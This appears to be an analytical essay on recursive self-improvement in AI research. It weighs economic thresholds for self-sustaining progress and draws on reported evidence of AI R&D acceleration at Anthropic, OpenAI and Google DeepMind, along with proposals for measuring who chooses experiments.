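Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps even more. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could sustain software progress on its own. As Jaffe and Sherburn describe it, each extra ECI point must increase effective research effort by more than 0.154 on a logarithmic scale, or about 17%. From reported productivity gains, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the increase at about 0.09 on the same scale, which is too low.

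They count only the extra research that better AI does per unit of compute spent running AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn also count the benefit of better taste, which gets more out of each experiment. A doubling every 4.6 ECI points equals ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151 per point, which is just under the threshold even if all research spending went on AI-directed experiments.

The thresholds in their paper fit a weighted sum:

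γ × (share spent on AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share spent on AI-directed experiments) > 0.154

Here γ is the return to researcher quality, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. The table shows how large γ must be for different spending mixes, based on this sum.

| Experiments | AI researchers | Human researchers | γ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.16 |
| 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.21 |
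| 20% | 47% | 33% | 0.27 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.31 |

With no human researchers, the loop sustains itself across most of the estimated range of γ. If a third of the money still goes to people, the loop needs a γ in the upper half of that range, and it fails completely once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. People matter this much because, in this calculation, the money spent on them buys no more research as AI improves.

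The result also depends on how fast taste grows. For a lab that splits its spending equally between experiments and AI researchers, the γ needed rises from 0.16 to 0.23 if taste doubles every 8.8 points, and to 0.26 if taste grows at the rate before GPT-5.2.

Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that γ doesn't already include experimental taste. This is questionable, because choosing good experiments is part of what makes a good researcher. If γ partly reflects that skill, adding taste separately counts it twice and makes self-sustaining progress look easier than it is.

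### Anthropic's reported acceleration

The most detailed outside evidence on how much AI speeds up research at a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

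The estimate relies heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

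METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. If so, a shortage of compute for experiments hasn't yet stopped AI from speeding up Anthropic's research. Agents may be making better use of experiments, or labour may still have been scarce enough for faster coding to help.

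Outsiders can't check which explanation is right. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR had access to data on training compute in each area of research, but no one can tell from the overall rate of progress whether people or agents decided how to use that compute.

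Anthropic's public estimate had been lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. In its private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

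### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger gain in research productivity. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, points out that overall progress also depends on training compute, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. She estimates that software progress would have to be two to three times as fast. In her formula, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so this would take four to nine times as much labour.

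Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12 times, from using internal models. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to hiring nine more people per researcher, because large teams lose time to coordination.

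If AI also doubled the company's experimental taste (how well it chooses experiments), the initial doubling would take 2 to 4.5 times as much labour under the same formula, instead of 4 to 9. A twofold acceleration could therefore come from a very large gain in labour alone, or from a smaller gain combined with better taste. If most of the acceleration came from coding, it could level off as experiments became the bottleneck, while gains in taste would still help.

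### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's September 2026 account of its research covers how the company uses agents in more detail than who chooses experiments, although people still set the research priorities. According to a Korean forum summary, *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), OpenAI based the account partly on its GPU allocation records and charted how that allocation changed under safety measures. Records like these could show how much compute agents' experiments use, but showing whether agents choose well would also require records of who proposed each experiment.

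OpenAI plans to give agents more of these decisions. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's planned automated researcher would set its own questions and run experiments with less human input. It would then have to choose problems as well as experiments, and the evidence that AI can choose problems well is weaker.

OpenAI updated its figures in November. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Checking runs well could save compute by catching faults early. But success on a task doesn't show that the task was worth doing, and OpenAI still described people as central to AI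 development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes research experiments among the outputs it measures. A rise in the number of experiments could come from better choices, but also from more GPUs, smaller experiments or faster coding.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index was rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment.

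We would expect this if coding were no longer the main limit on progress. But given the 88% figure, the limit may instead have been people's time to direct and correct the agents. The figure covers code changes, so we can't tell from it who chose the experiments or divided up the compute. DeepMind's account has since changed. In an interview that The News International published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

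### Measuring who makes the decisions

Companies could measure more directly what role agents play in choosing experiments. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes tracking how far AI has automated each of more than 60 research tasks, an approach modelled on a US database that breaks jobs into tasks. Its scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work but a person still makes the decisions, while at level 4 AI leads and a person supervises.

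Epoch AI also suggests sorting companies' internal usage logs into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". This would separate two skills that current reports combine. However, an agent could make most of the decisions about experiments without making them well. To estimate the gain from better choice of experiments, a company would need to give agents and people similar research problems and equal GPU hours, then compare how much the resulting methods improved its models at full scale.
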